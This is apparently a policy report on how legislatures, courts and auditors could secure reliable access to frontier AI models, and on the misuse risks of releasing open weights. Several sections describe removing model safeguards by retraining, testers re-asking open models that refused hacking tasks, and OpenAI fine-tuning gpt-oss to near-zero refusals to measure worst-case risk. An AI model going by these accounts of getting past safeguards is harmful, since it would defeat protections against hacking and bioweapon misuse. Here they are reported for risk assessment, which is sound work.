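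A developer could publish the weights of a near-frontier model, for example three months after offering it to customers. Nobody would have to choose who gets access, so small newspapers and opposition parties that no company or ministry would ever pick could use it too. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains why this is the riskiest way to provide access. People can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by retraining it, sometimes by accident, and the developer can't recall the weights afterwards. Licence terms offer little protection, since Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models although the licence forbade it. The paper would allow open release only where there is credible evidence that developers can contain the risks. The strategy capabilities that Forethought groups together are the most likely to pass that test, and hacking is the least likely.

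A developer could instead give the weights to selected institutions, which would run them on their own hardware. A court could then investigate the developer without the developer seeing its questions, and nobody outside could switch the model off. The main danger is theft, since the weights of a trillion-parameter model fit on a portable drive. A thief who copied them from a parliament's server room would have the same access as if they had been released publicly, and perhaps nobody else would know. The institution would also need a contract entitling it to each new version, or its model would be out of date within months.

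An institution with guaranteed access to a hosted model needs none of that equipment. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. Suppose a legislature wants to check 20,000 military contracts of 33,000 tokens each, roughly 50 pages, and get a 2,000-token report on each. Reading would cost $16,500 and writing $5,000, far less than one eight-chip server. Hacking costs much more per task. A single attempt that used 100 million tokens, the limit AISI set in its tests, would cost at least $2,500 at the same prices before any discount.

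A host can see what its customers ask and change what they get. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy, since reversed after criticism, that could silently degrade the model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. An auditor who retrains models to look for hidden loyalties might be mistaken for such a user. A checking institution's contract would therefore have to rule out secret changes and let the institution test for them, for example by repeating a fixed set of questions every week.

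The most modest form is a standing team that runs open models. Each institution keeps a few engineers and a server, and switches to each better open model within weeks of its release. This adds no misuse risk, because the models are already public. But the team's models still trail the leading ones by several months, and the team has to check every model it downloads for loyalties planted by the developer.

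| Form | Misuse risk | Revocability | Privacy from the developer | Ageing | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-frontier weights for everyone | Highest, since anyone can remove the safeguards | None | Full | Grows old until the next release | Servers and staff, or rented computing power |
| Weights held by selected institutions | Low unless someone steals or leaks a copy | The developer can withhold new versions but can't switch off the old one | Full | Grows old unless a contract supplies new versions | Highest, because of the security needed |
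| Guaranteed access to a hosted model | Low while the host monitors use | The host can cut access off at once, whatever the contract promises | Little, unless the contract limits what the host keeps | The host keeps it current | Cheap for reading, expensive for hacking |
| Standing team with trailing open models | None added | None | Full | Stays several months behind | Steady, since salaries continue when there is little to do |

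Institutions can combine these forms. A standing team can use its own open model for confidential work and a hosted frontier model for the few jobs that need one. If the host cuts it off, the team can fall back on its open model, which is several months behind. For a parliament, this combination looks better than any single form. Holding the weights of a frontier model would suit very few bodies, perhaps a national auditor with its own secure facility.

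### Project Glasswing

Anthropic and OpenAI have both given selected organisations early, hosted access to models that are good at hacking, without handing over the weights.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, named eleven launch partners, nearly all technology companies or banks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, promised up to $100 million in free usage and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. On 2 June, it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including operators of power, water and healthcare systems. It chose organisations for which a software breach would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

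Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, in an update also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Anthropic model two versions before. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, most of them from outside security firms, checked 1,752 reported flaws that the model had rated serious. They confirmed that 91% were real and that 62% were serious.

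Fixing the flaws went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source software, and they had patched 75 of them, about 14%. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reports. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) wrote that almost nothing had been patched, that something about the data looked wrong to him, and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. Anthropic said the count was low because the usual 90-day period for fixing reported flaws was still running, it was probably missing some patches, and maintainers had too much to do. It withholds details so that attackers can't use them. For many flaws it published a hash, a short code computed from the full description, so that outsiders can later check that the description hasn't changed. The hash doesn't show how serious a flaw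 is, so Schneier's complaint stands until the details come out.

In the three weeks before that update, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says they were faster than the open-source maintainers largely because they were fixing their own code. This suggests that having engineers with the authority to make changes can matter more than having the strongest model, which should encourage institutions that can't get into a programme like Glasswing but do control their own systems.

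The terms of access also affected who could learn of a danger. At first, partners had to keep their findings within their own organisations. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argued that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent cyber risks, as Quartz (2026) reported. Anthropic changed the rule in May, and partners may now tell regulators, open-source maintainers and the press, among others, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. In a power grab, a cloud company that found signs of intrusion into a parliament's systems could now warn the parliament or a newspaper without breaking its contract with Anthropic.

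Anthropic suggested at the launch that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might be the best long-term home for such work. In October 2026 it moved Glasswing's members into a programme that it runs itself. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access, and the company aims to answer applicants within seven business days. Anthropic and the US government together examine every new applicant for the highest level in depth, and Anthropic may narrow or withdraw anyone's access. To detect misuse, the company keeps data on how members use the models. Some organisations are exempt, and the company plans to let others store the data in systems they control.

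Two of the conditions affect checking institutions. Members may use the programme on their own code, products and infrastructure. They need separate approval to examine a customer's systems, and that approval covers only systems the customer owns or operates. These terms would not cover an auditor who wanted to examine an unwilling AI company's model. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might pass the capability on or use it for something else. That caution is useful against a power grab, since a usurper would probably work through such bodies.

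### OpenAI's trusted access and Daybreak

OpenAI gives access to far more organisations. It began by vetting security researchers and companies through Trusted Access for Cyber, then in 2026 built a larger programme, Daybreak, around that scheme. Daybreak includes access to models and a project with the security firm Trail of Bits to find and fix flaws in open-source software, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. OpenAI also gave an earlier specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to CAISI and AISI so they could evaluate its hacking ability.

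Under OpenAI's terms as of late November 2026, Daybreak has two levels. Daybreak Blue gives approved users fewer refusals on ordinary models for work such as analysing malware and responding to attacks. Daybreak Red, for approved organisations only, adds specialised hacking models, the strongest of which, GPT-6 Cyber, needs further approval. Governments can apply. Members may test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorisation, which gives an auditor more room than Anthropic's terms do. But OpenAI states that no contract or purchase guarantees access, so an institution that wanted a guaranteed right would have to negotiate it outside the standard programme.

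OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (September 2026) promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help, which the company hoped defenders would use within six months. It gave priority to water and electricity suppliers, state and local governments, small banks and charities. By then, thousands of people in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, including defence and law enforcement organisations, already used Daybreak. OpenAI had earlier offered up to $1 million in free usage to states and utilities affected by attacks on American water systems. It reported that teams wrote and tested fixes without interrupting the water supply, but didn't give a count of flaws fixed.

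The offer to state and local governments is the closest either programme comes to equipping a check on national power. American states run elections and have their own police, courts and legislatures, so a state whose systems are hard to hack is harder for a president to coerce. But OpenAI's stated purpose is to protect essential services, and a state would have to decide for itself to use the help on its election offices or courts.

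### The institutions that these programmes left out

Neither company publishes a full list of members, so a legislature or court could be among them. Anthropic has named none, and neither kind of institution would meet its criterion for choosing members, because hardly anyone else depends on their software. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview before the June expansion. Lobbying favours organisations that can afford it and know the model exists.

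The governments that got access got it through their executive branches. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the US National Security Agency, which conducts electronic espionage, was using Mythos Preview in April and CAISI was reportedly testing it, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks, had no access at that point. BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* reported that Canada got access in June through its cyber security centre, which belongs to the country's signals intelligence agency, and noted that Canada still depends on the will of an American company. These agencies do defensive work, but if a head of government attempted a power grab, they would be under his orders, and the opposition and the courts would have nothing comparable.

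European institutions waited months for access to Anthropic's Mythos models. The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several governments demanded access after learning that Mythos Preview had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use. No European institution could see the findings. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss the model with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because of the short notice. In September 2026, the European Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5, and Techzine reports that ENISA may use it only for defence. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) notes that the agency already had two OpenAI models. ENISA could use those while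 it waited for Anthropic, which is a practical argument for arranging access with more than one developer.

Some institutions also restrict themselves. In March 2026, US Senate administrators approved the chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot for use with official Senate data. FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data* adds that the Senate's AI policy isn't public and that the federal courts' rules are also obscure. NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026) reported that, as of September, Senate staff still could not use AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. The approved chatbots can't open Senate drives, shared folders or email by themselves, so a staff member who wanted to check 20,000 contracts would have to feed them to a chatbot by hand.

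The Senate has reasons for this caution. Daniel Schuman, who runs the nonpartisan American Governance Institute, told NPR that tools that can send data elsewhere are a significant risk for Congress, though he thought institutional incentives better explained the slowness. An agent with access to everything in a legislature would also be well placed to spy for its developer, or for someone who had hacked the developer. A standing team running an open model on the Senate's own servers would address much of this worry, because the data would stay on those servers.

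### Cyber defence programmes as a check on power

Glasswing and Daybreak make it harder to seize power by hijacking military AI, because a hijacker needs unknown flaws and each one that a partner fixes leaves him one fewer to use. Parliaments, courts and newspapers benefit without joining, because they use the same operating systems and browsers as everyone else. But the fixes protect weapons only where the weapons share that software. Forethought would have given priority to the armed forces' own systems and the AI companies' overseers, whereas Anthropic started with software that the whole economy uses.

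The programmes add little for the other routes. Finding a secret loyalty takes AI research ability and access to the developer's records, whereas both programmes are about hacking. Gradual removal of checks mostly involves legal and political work. Ordinary commercial models are already useful for that work and require no special admission. A legislature worried about this route should buy those models, or set up a team to run open ones, before lobbying to get into Daybreak.

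The programmes also create a new dependence, because Anthropic and one country's executive branch jointly vet new applicants for Anthropic's highest level of access. If that executive branch is the threat, it could use vetting meant to keep out criminals to keep out its opponents as well. An admissions panel could reduce this danger if the legislature, the courts and allied governments each appointed some of its members and any one member could admit an institution at their own risk. Misuse would become somewhat more likely, because one careless member could let in the wrong applicant.

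The procedures are still worth copying. Anthropic and OpenAI have shown that a developer can vet organisations within weeks, sort them into levels of access, monitor what they do and widen the group as defences improve. A programme for checking institutions could use the same procedures but admit organisations based on whether they could detect, refuse or reverse a power grab. It would let members examine other people's systems where a law or a court authorises them to. It would also have to keep members' questions private from the developer, at least when the developer is under investigation.

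## Checking that promised access would survive a crisis

Hosted access is cheap for reading and legal work, but the developer can end it. The executive can also order the developer to stop serving an institution, or order everyone under its authority to stop using the developer's models. The host can degrade the service without announcing it, or let the people under investigation see the questions.

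In 2026 the US executive branch cut off or delayed access to leading models several times. People disagree about its motives, but a parliament can still learn from these cases how quickly access can disappear and how long it takes to come back.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

According to GSA (2025), the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, made a deal with Anthropic in August 2025 that let agencies in the executive, legislative and judicial branches use its model Claude for up to a year for $1 each. Congress and the courts could have a leading company's model almost free, which comes close to prepositioning.

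That autumn the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop its limits on military use and accept "all lawful uses". The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes what followed. Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, two uses that someone seizing power would want. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers who might sabotage or subvert government systems, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

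Anthropic refused, and on the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as Defense. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. GSA suspended Claude on the government's shared AI platform that day, and the government's personnel office blocked it. According to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026), a GSA official said the deal covering all three branches of government was also over.

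So the executive branch ended an agreement that also served Congress and the courts, over a dispute that involved neither. The practical harm to Congress may have been small, since the Senate approved chatbots from three other companies the next month. But an institution that gets its AI through an executive purchasing agency can lose access in an afternoon.

The announcement also had effects beyond what the law required. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Defense Department contracts. Around that time, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about what the measures meant for them. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the US drug regulator. A cloud company that hosts a parliament's model and also sells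 to the army might be just as cautious, and stop hosting the model before anyone had the legal power to force it to.

Anthropic sued on 9 March, and Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. GSA then restored Claude to its platform. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond first. Her ruling protects a supplier's right to speak, but it doesn't give users a right to keep a supplier's model. It doesn't oblige any agency to use Claude, and agencies can still end their contracts lawfully.

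Anthropic lost a parallel case in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia, where it challenged a separate designation that Hegseth had made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases during a war. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

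National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in the California case covers an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, while the 2018 law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training restrictions into a model counts as manipulating it, even without bad intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because, on that reading, the government could designate any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive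 in three major cases since 2018.

MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's concern that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. A legislature that relies on a hosted model has the same reason to worry that its host could decide whether the model works when needed. National Law Review points out that, under the ruling, the government could treat an online software company as a risk simply because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

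The Pentagon's own version of Claude was better protected than that. Undisputed evidence in the California case showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model after the department had deployed it, and could not see what users asked it. A monitoring tool scored requests for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. The government eventually dropped its claim that the company had a back door. A developer can therefore supply a frontier model without being able to withdraw or monitor it. A legislature could ask for the same terms, though it would still depend on whoever ran the computers.

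### The June order, the export controls and GPT-5.6

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop classified tests of hacking ability and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers by 1 August. Under that framework, the government would get a covered model up to 30 days before any trusted partner and would help the developer choose those partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

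The order also helps some checking institutions. It tells agencies to give state and local authorities wider access to AI tools for cyber defence (Rubin, Gass et al., 2026), but it leaves the federal executive in charge of that access.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls barred foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's foreign employees, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The government feared that users could get around the models' safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone. Even the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports.

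On 26 June, Commerce allowed about 100 organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Fortune reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. He could have meant a technical fix or something broader, and an institution that relied on the model would want to know which.

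The government applied a milder form of the same control to OpenAI. On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, offered it only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Quartz (2026) reported that the general release began on 9 July, after the administration had approved it. If an opposition party had joined such a preview, the executive would have known that it had the model.

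| Measure | Who lost access or had to wait | For how long | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's order against Anthropic | Federal agencies | About four weeks from 27 February | A court suspended it |
| Designation under the 2018 law | Defense Department and its contractors, within 180 days | Still in force in November | Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
| Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | All customers | At least 14 days for Mythos 5, 19 for Fable 5 | Commerce withdrew them |
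| GPT-5.6 preview | Everyone outside a small group | 13 days | The administration approved release |

These delays were an inconvenience for most users. The export controls applied to two models, so customers could fall back on older ones. But a two-week interruption that started the same morning as a coup would last through the coup's whole open phase.

### Whether the executive now licenses frontier models

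The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only. Developers had just seen Commerce force two models off the market, so a request from the same government was hard to refuse. The president now sets the standards, influences who gets a model early and decides when the public gets it, all without explicit authority from Congress.

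The Center's most worrying example comes from elections. Under secret rules, the administration could accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner, refuse the Democratic National Committee, and never tell anyone. The Center doesn't claim that this has happened.

The security case for the restrictions is reasonable. Mythos 5 was Anthropic's strongest hacking model, and if its safeguards could be beaten, each day of open access gave criminals and foreign services more time to use it. An export rule can take effect at once, while Congress would need months to legislate. Commerce's stated reason for withdrawing the restrictions, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, was a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong people. Commerce also restored Mythos 5 to cyber defenders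 first. The Center concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

Critics doubted that the controls kept anything from attackers. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Nextgov that the controls restricted only organisations that urgently needed to test their own systems. Nextgov added that Chinese open models were beginning to show similar abilities. GLM-5.3 was out by September, which strengthened this objection.

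The word "licensing" fits GPT-5.6 better than Mythos 5, because OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 after finishing it until the government agreed. Mythos 5 was already on sale when Commerce removed it for a stated security reason, and Commerce restored it within three weeks. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the June order voluntary in form but noted that it creates a permanent system, including tests run by the NSA. For a court or a newspaper, the label matters less than the fact that the executive helps choose who gets a new model first, under rules that outsiders cannot read.

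The Center wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to public disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. These conditions would apply whatever legal power the executive used, and would also cover restrictions on open-weight models. By the time the Center wrote, several senators had asked the administration about the framework, and members of Congress had introduced the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which the Center calls early attempts.

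### Protections against withdrawal, and who could defeat them

A law could give named institutions the right to use the same models as the executive, from the same day, under their own contracts and budgets. If the law required access to continue until a court ordered otherwise, a president would have to go to court before cutting off the legislature. The law would have to cover every power the executive might use against an institution, because the executive needs only one that works. Anthropic won under one procurement law and lost under another, and neither case concerned the export controls that Commerce used. The right wouldn't help if a president ignored it and frightened the developer into ignoring it too. In a gradual power grab, his party could repeal the law.

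Using several providers protects against one company's failure or betrayal, and against an order aimed at one company. It protects much less against a government with authority over all of them. In the last days of June, Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was limited to partners, both because of the same administration. An institution using both would have been left with older models from each. Adding a provider in an allied country, or an open model on the institution's own servers, helps more than adding a third American company. Providers that run their models in the same cloud company's data centres should count as one, because whoever controls those data centres could cut them all off.

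Judicial review worked in the Anthropic case, but slowly. The injunction came 27 days after the president's order, ten of which passed before Anthropic sued. At the same pace, a challenge to the export controls would have produced an injunction on 9 July, nine days after Commerce had withdrawn them. Courts moving at that pace are fast enough to counter an elected leader who takes years to remove the checks on his power, but too slow to help in a coup.

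Courts also defer to the executive in emergencies, and a usurper is likely to claim one. The Washington judges excused the lack of a prior hearing by citing urgency and the war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic was also a rich company suing over its own rights. A parliamentary library that lost access to its model would need its own legal right to bring a case, and a supplier wanting to keep the government's goodwill might not sue on its behalf. A usurper can defeat judicial review by moving faster than the court, filling it with his supporters, or disobeying its ruling.

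Escrow would let an institution obtain a model's weights only when it needed them. The developer would deposit an encrypted copy with an independent custodian, and n people would each hold a share of the key. Any k shares would be enough to rebuild the key, and fewer would reveal nothing about it. A thief would need k shares, while a usurper would have to stop n − k + 1 holders to block release. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so for a fixed n, making release harder to block makes theft easier.

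If any three of five shares are enough to rebuild the key, a usurper with an independent 30% chance of stopping each holder blocks release about 16% of the time, the same as in the earlier example of approval by majority vote. If any two shares are enough, he must stop four holders, and his chance falls to about 3%. But if each share also has a 2% chance of reaching a thief, requiring only two shares raises the chance that the thief can rebuild the key from about 1 in 13,000 to about 1 in 260. That is a substantial added risk for a model with dangerous hacking abilities, although the thief would still have to obtain the encrypted weights.

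The release trigger needs as much care as the key. The executive could block a trigger that requires its agreement, and a trigger that requires a court's finding fails if the court is closed. A better rule would let the holders release the weights once the host has refused service for 72 hours, unless a court named in the agreement ordered the refusal. A second trigger could be the legislature's failure to send a weekly confirmation that it is still free to meet. A usurper could force the clerk to send that message, and a software fault could stop it when there is no crisis, so release should require the holders' agreement rather than happen automatically.

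The developer could defeat escrow by depositing an old or damaged copy, so the custodian should run each deposit on its own servers and compare the answers with those of the hosted model. The executive could also defeat escrow by seizing the custodian or forbidding the deposit. A custodian in an allied country is harder to seize, but the June controls barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5, and a government could apply a similar rule to the deposit. The legal permission and the first copy would both have to be in place before a crisis, and even then the executive could block later versions.

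Drills are the cheapest protection, and institutions can start them without anyone's permission. On 2 March, three days after the president's order, the Department of Health and Human Services told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". A drill would have given them that information beforehand. Twice a year, without warning, technical staff could block the main model on a working day and time how long a team takes to finish a real job, such as checking a batch of contracts, with the backup. In another drill, they could secretly swap in a weaker model to see whether anyone notices, since a host could degrade the service in the same way. Drills won't protect an institution if its leaders skip them or hold them only in quiet weeks. A usurper with an informant inside would also learn from the drills which server to seize first.

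### What downloaded weights do and do not protect against

If an institution has downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't take the model back or see the institution's questions. Export controls or a new company policy may later block the next version, but the downloaded copy will work as before.

A copy of a model's weights is useless without computers to run it. A newspaper that rents its servers can lose them as easily as it could lose access to a hosted model, perhaps through the same kind of order. A parliament with its own server still needs electricity, and soldiers can enter the building where the server is kept. Copying the weights is easy, so several bodies in different cities can each keep a copy. Servers are expensive, so a legislature could arrange in advance to use a state government's or an allied parliament's machines, and test the arrangement in its drills.

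Having a model's weights also doesn't protect users from a superior who orders them to stop using it. The Defense Department had a version of Claude that Anthropic could not switch off, but began removing it on Hegseth's orders. A president could likewise order an auditor inside the executive branch to delete its model. An auditor that answers to the legislature could refuse, although police could still seize the server.

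A downloaded model also falls behind the leader's. If task length keeps doubling every four months and the institution gets a new copy every six, then just before each update the leader's model can handle tasks about 2.8 times as long. Updating every three months would cut that to about 1.7 times. Both figures exclude any head start the leader already has.

### Signs that a guarantee is only nominal

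A promise of access that looks solid in a press release can still fail the first time it is tested. An institution should be suspicious of a promise if any of the following is true.

- An executive agency holds the contract on the institution's behalf, as GSA did for Congress and the courts.
- The host may suspend service at its own discretion, or whenever a government asks, without telling the institution why.
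- The developer's only penalty for cutting off service is a refund. A legislature in a crisis needs the model back, and money won't help it.
- The price is a token amount for a short period, and nothing obliges the developer to renew. GSA's $1 deal ran for up to a year.
- The right binds the company but not the government, or protects against only one of the laws the government could use.
- The executive sees the list of users or helps to choose them, or the rules for choosing them are secret.
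- The institution can't tell which version of the model is answering, who can read its logs or how long the host keeps them.
- The backup runs in the same company's data centres as the main service.
- Nobody outside the developer has ever loaded the escrowed weights, or the people holding the key all owe their jobs to one office.
- Staff have never had to work through a day without the main model.

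## Weighing the misuse cost of early release

If a developer publishes the weights of a near-frontier model early, both checking institutions and criminals get a tool that nobody can switch off. Criminals may misuse the model for years, but most of that harm would probably have happened anyway, because open models have trailed closed ones by only a few months and someone else would probably have published a comparable model. The harm to count against early release is the extra harm people do before that comparable model would have appeared.

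An estimate of the harm from early release should count only the harm that the new model adds, which researchers call marginal risk. A criminal without the new model could still use older open models, search engines, and closed models whose safeguards he may be able to evade. If no comparable open model ever followed, the added harm would last as long as the capability stayed dangerous, though the institutions would also benefit for longer.

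The extra months of misuse are also likely to be the most harmful. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders who have the closed models can act before criminals get similar abilities without the safeguards. Suppose criminals could do 100 units of harm a month with a capability when it first appears in a closed model, and that this falls by ten units each month as defenders fix flaws. If an open model arrives after eight months, criminals do 20 units of harm in the first month and 10 in the next, or 30 in total. If it arrives after four months, they do 210. Releasing four months earlier therefore adds 180 units of harm, or 45 for each extra month, three times the monthly average after the later release. Extrapolating from the damage that today's open models do would therefore underestimate the harm of early release, unless early release also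 helped defenders fix flaws much faster.

### How much AI helps people make biological weapons

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public randomised trial of whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, so the trial resembled using an open model with its safeguards removed. Participants had to work out for themselves how to do tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence.

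Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, but the difference was slightly too small to be statistically significant. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

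The trial can't rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but so few people did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also warn against treating the result as a worst case, since models and people's skill at using them keep improving.

AI helps novices much more when the work is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of biosecurity tasks. On three of the four sets with expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, adds that people with some university biology may gain more than novices,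 because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI gave people with more biology experience extra help in growing cells, but most of their participants had very little experience.

Laboratory skill may also become less of a barrier. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test that major AI companies use, found that leading models match or exceed experts on tasks that combine biology and programming. In the same study, an OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which assembled pieces of DNA. An attacker would still need the robot and the materials, but less hands-on practice.

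Almost 90% of Zhang's participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. If closed models already give this help, an open model adds little harm. But closed models have become stricter. Scott Alexander jokes in Astral Codex Ten about how quickly Anthropic's Claude Fable "seizes up" when asked a biology question. The better such safeguards work, the more harm an equally knowledgeable open model could add.

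### How much open models help hackers

AISI and CAISI have tested hacking more directly than anyone has tested biology. CAISI reports that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from writing exploits or attacking a simulated company network, and that the model completed the attack once in ten attempts. Open models' safeguards did little to hinder AISI's tests either, and when DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, the testers asked again.

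Open models also make attacks cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for Z.ai's open GLM-5.2. The gap was far larger between the closed Claude Opus 4.5, at $12.50 per task, and the open V4-Pro, at $0.28.

A criminal who could get past a closed model's safeguards would do better with the closed model. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same network attack in two of ten attempts in the spring, about three months before Kimi K3 existed. How much open models add to misuse therefore depends largely on how well closed models' safeguards hold. Researchers have measured what the models can do, but not how many more crimes people commit because of them.

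Z.ai considered the danger of misuse serious enough to release GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first, other users then got hosted access, and the weights came last. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe this process in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI. They argue that developers should judge an open model by the most dangerous version someone else could make from it, and should therefore set a lower danger threshold for open models than for closed ones.

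### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

Before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to build the most dangerous version they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, pointed out that testing whether a model refuses bad requests reveals little if an attacker can retrain it. They imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills and at least a million dollars for computing power but couldn't have built such a model from scratch.

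Researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero with little loss of ability. They then trained one version in biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and another on puzzles from hacking competitions.

The biology version answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of the company's own biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help creating known biological threats. Training on hacking barely changed the model's results, and no version succeeded on any simulated network without hints from the researchers. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that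 even the retrained model did not reach "High" in either field.

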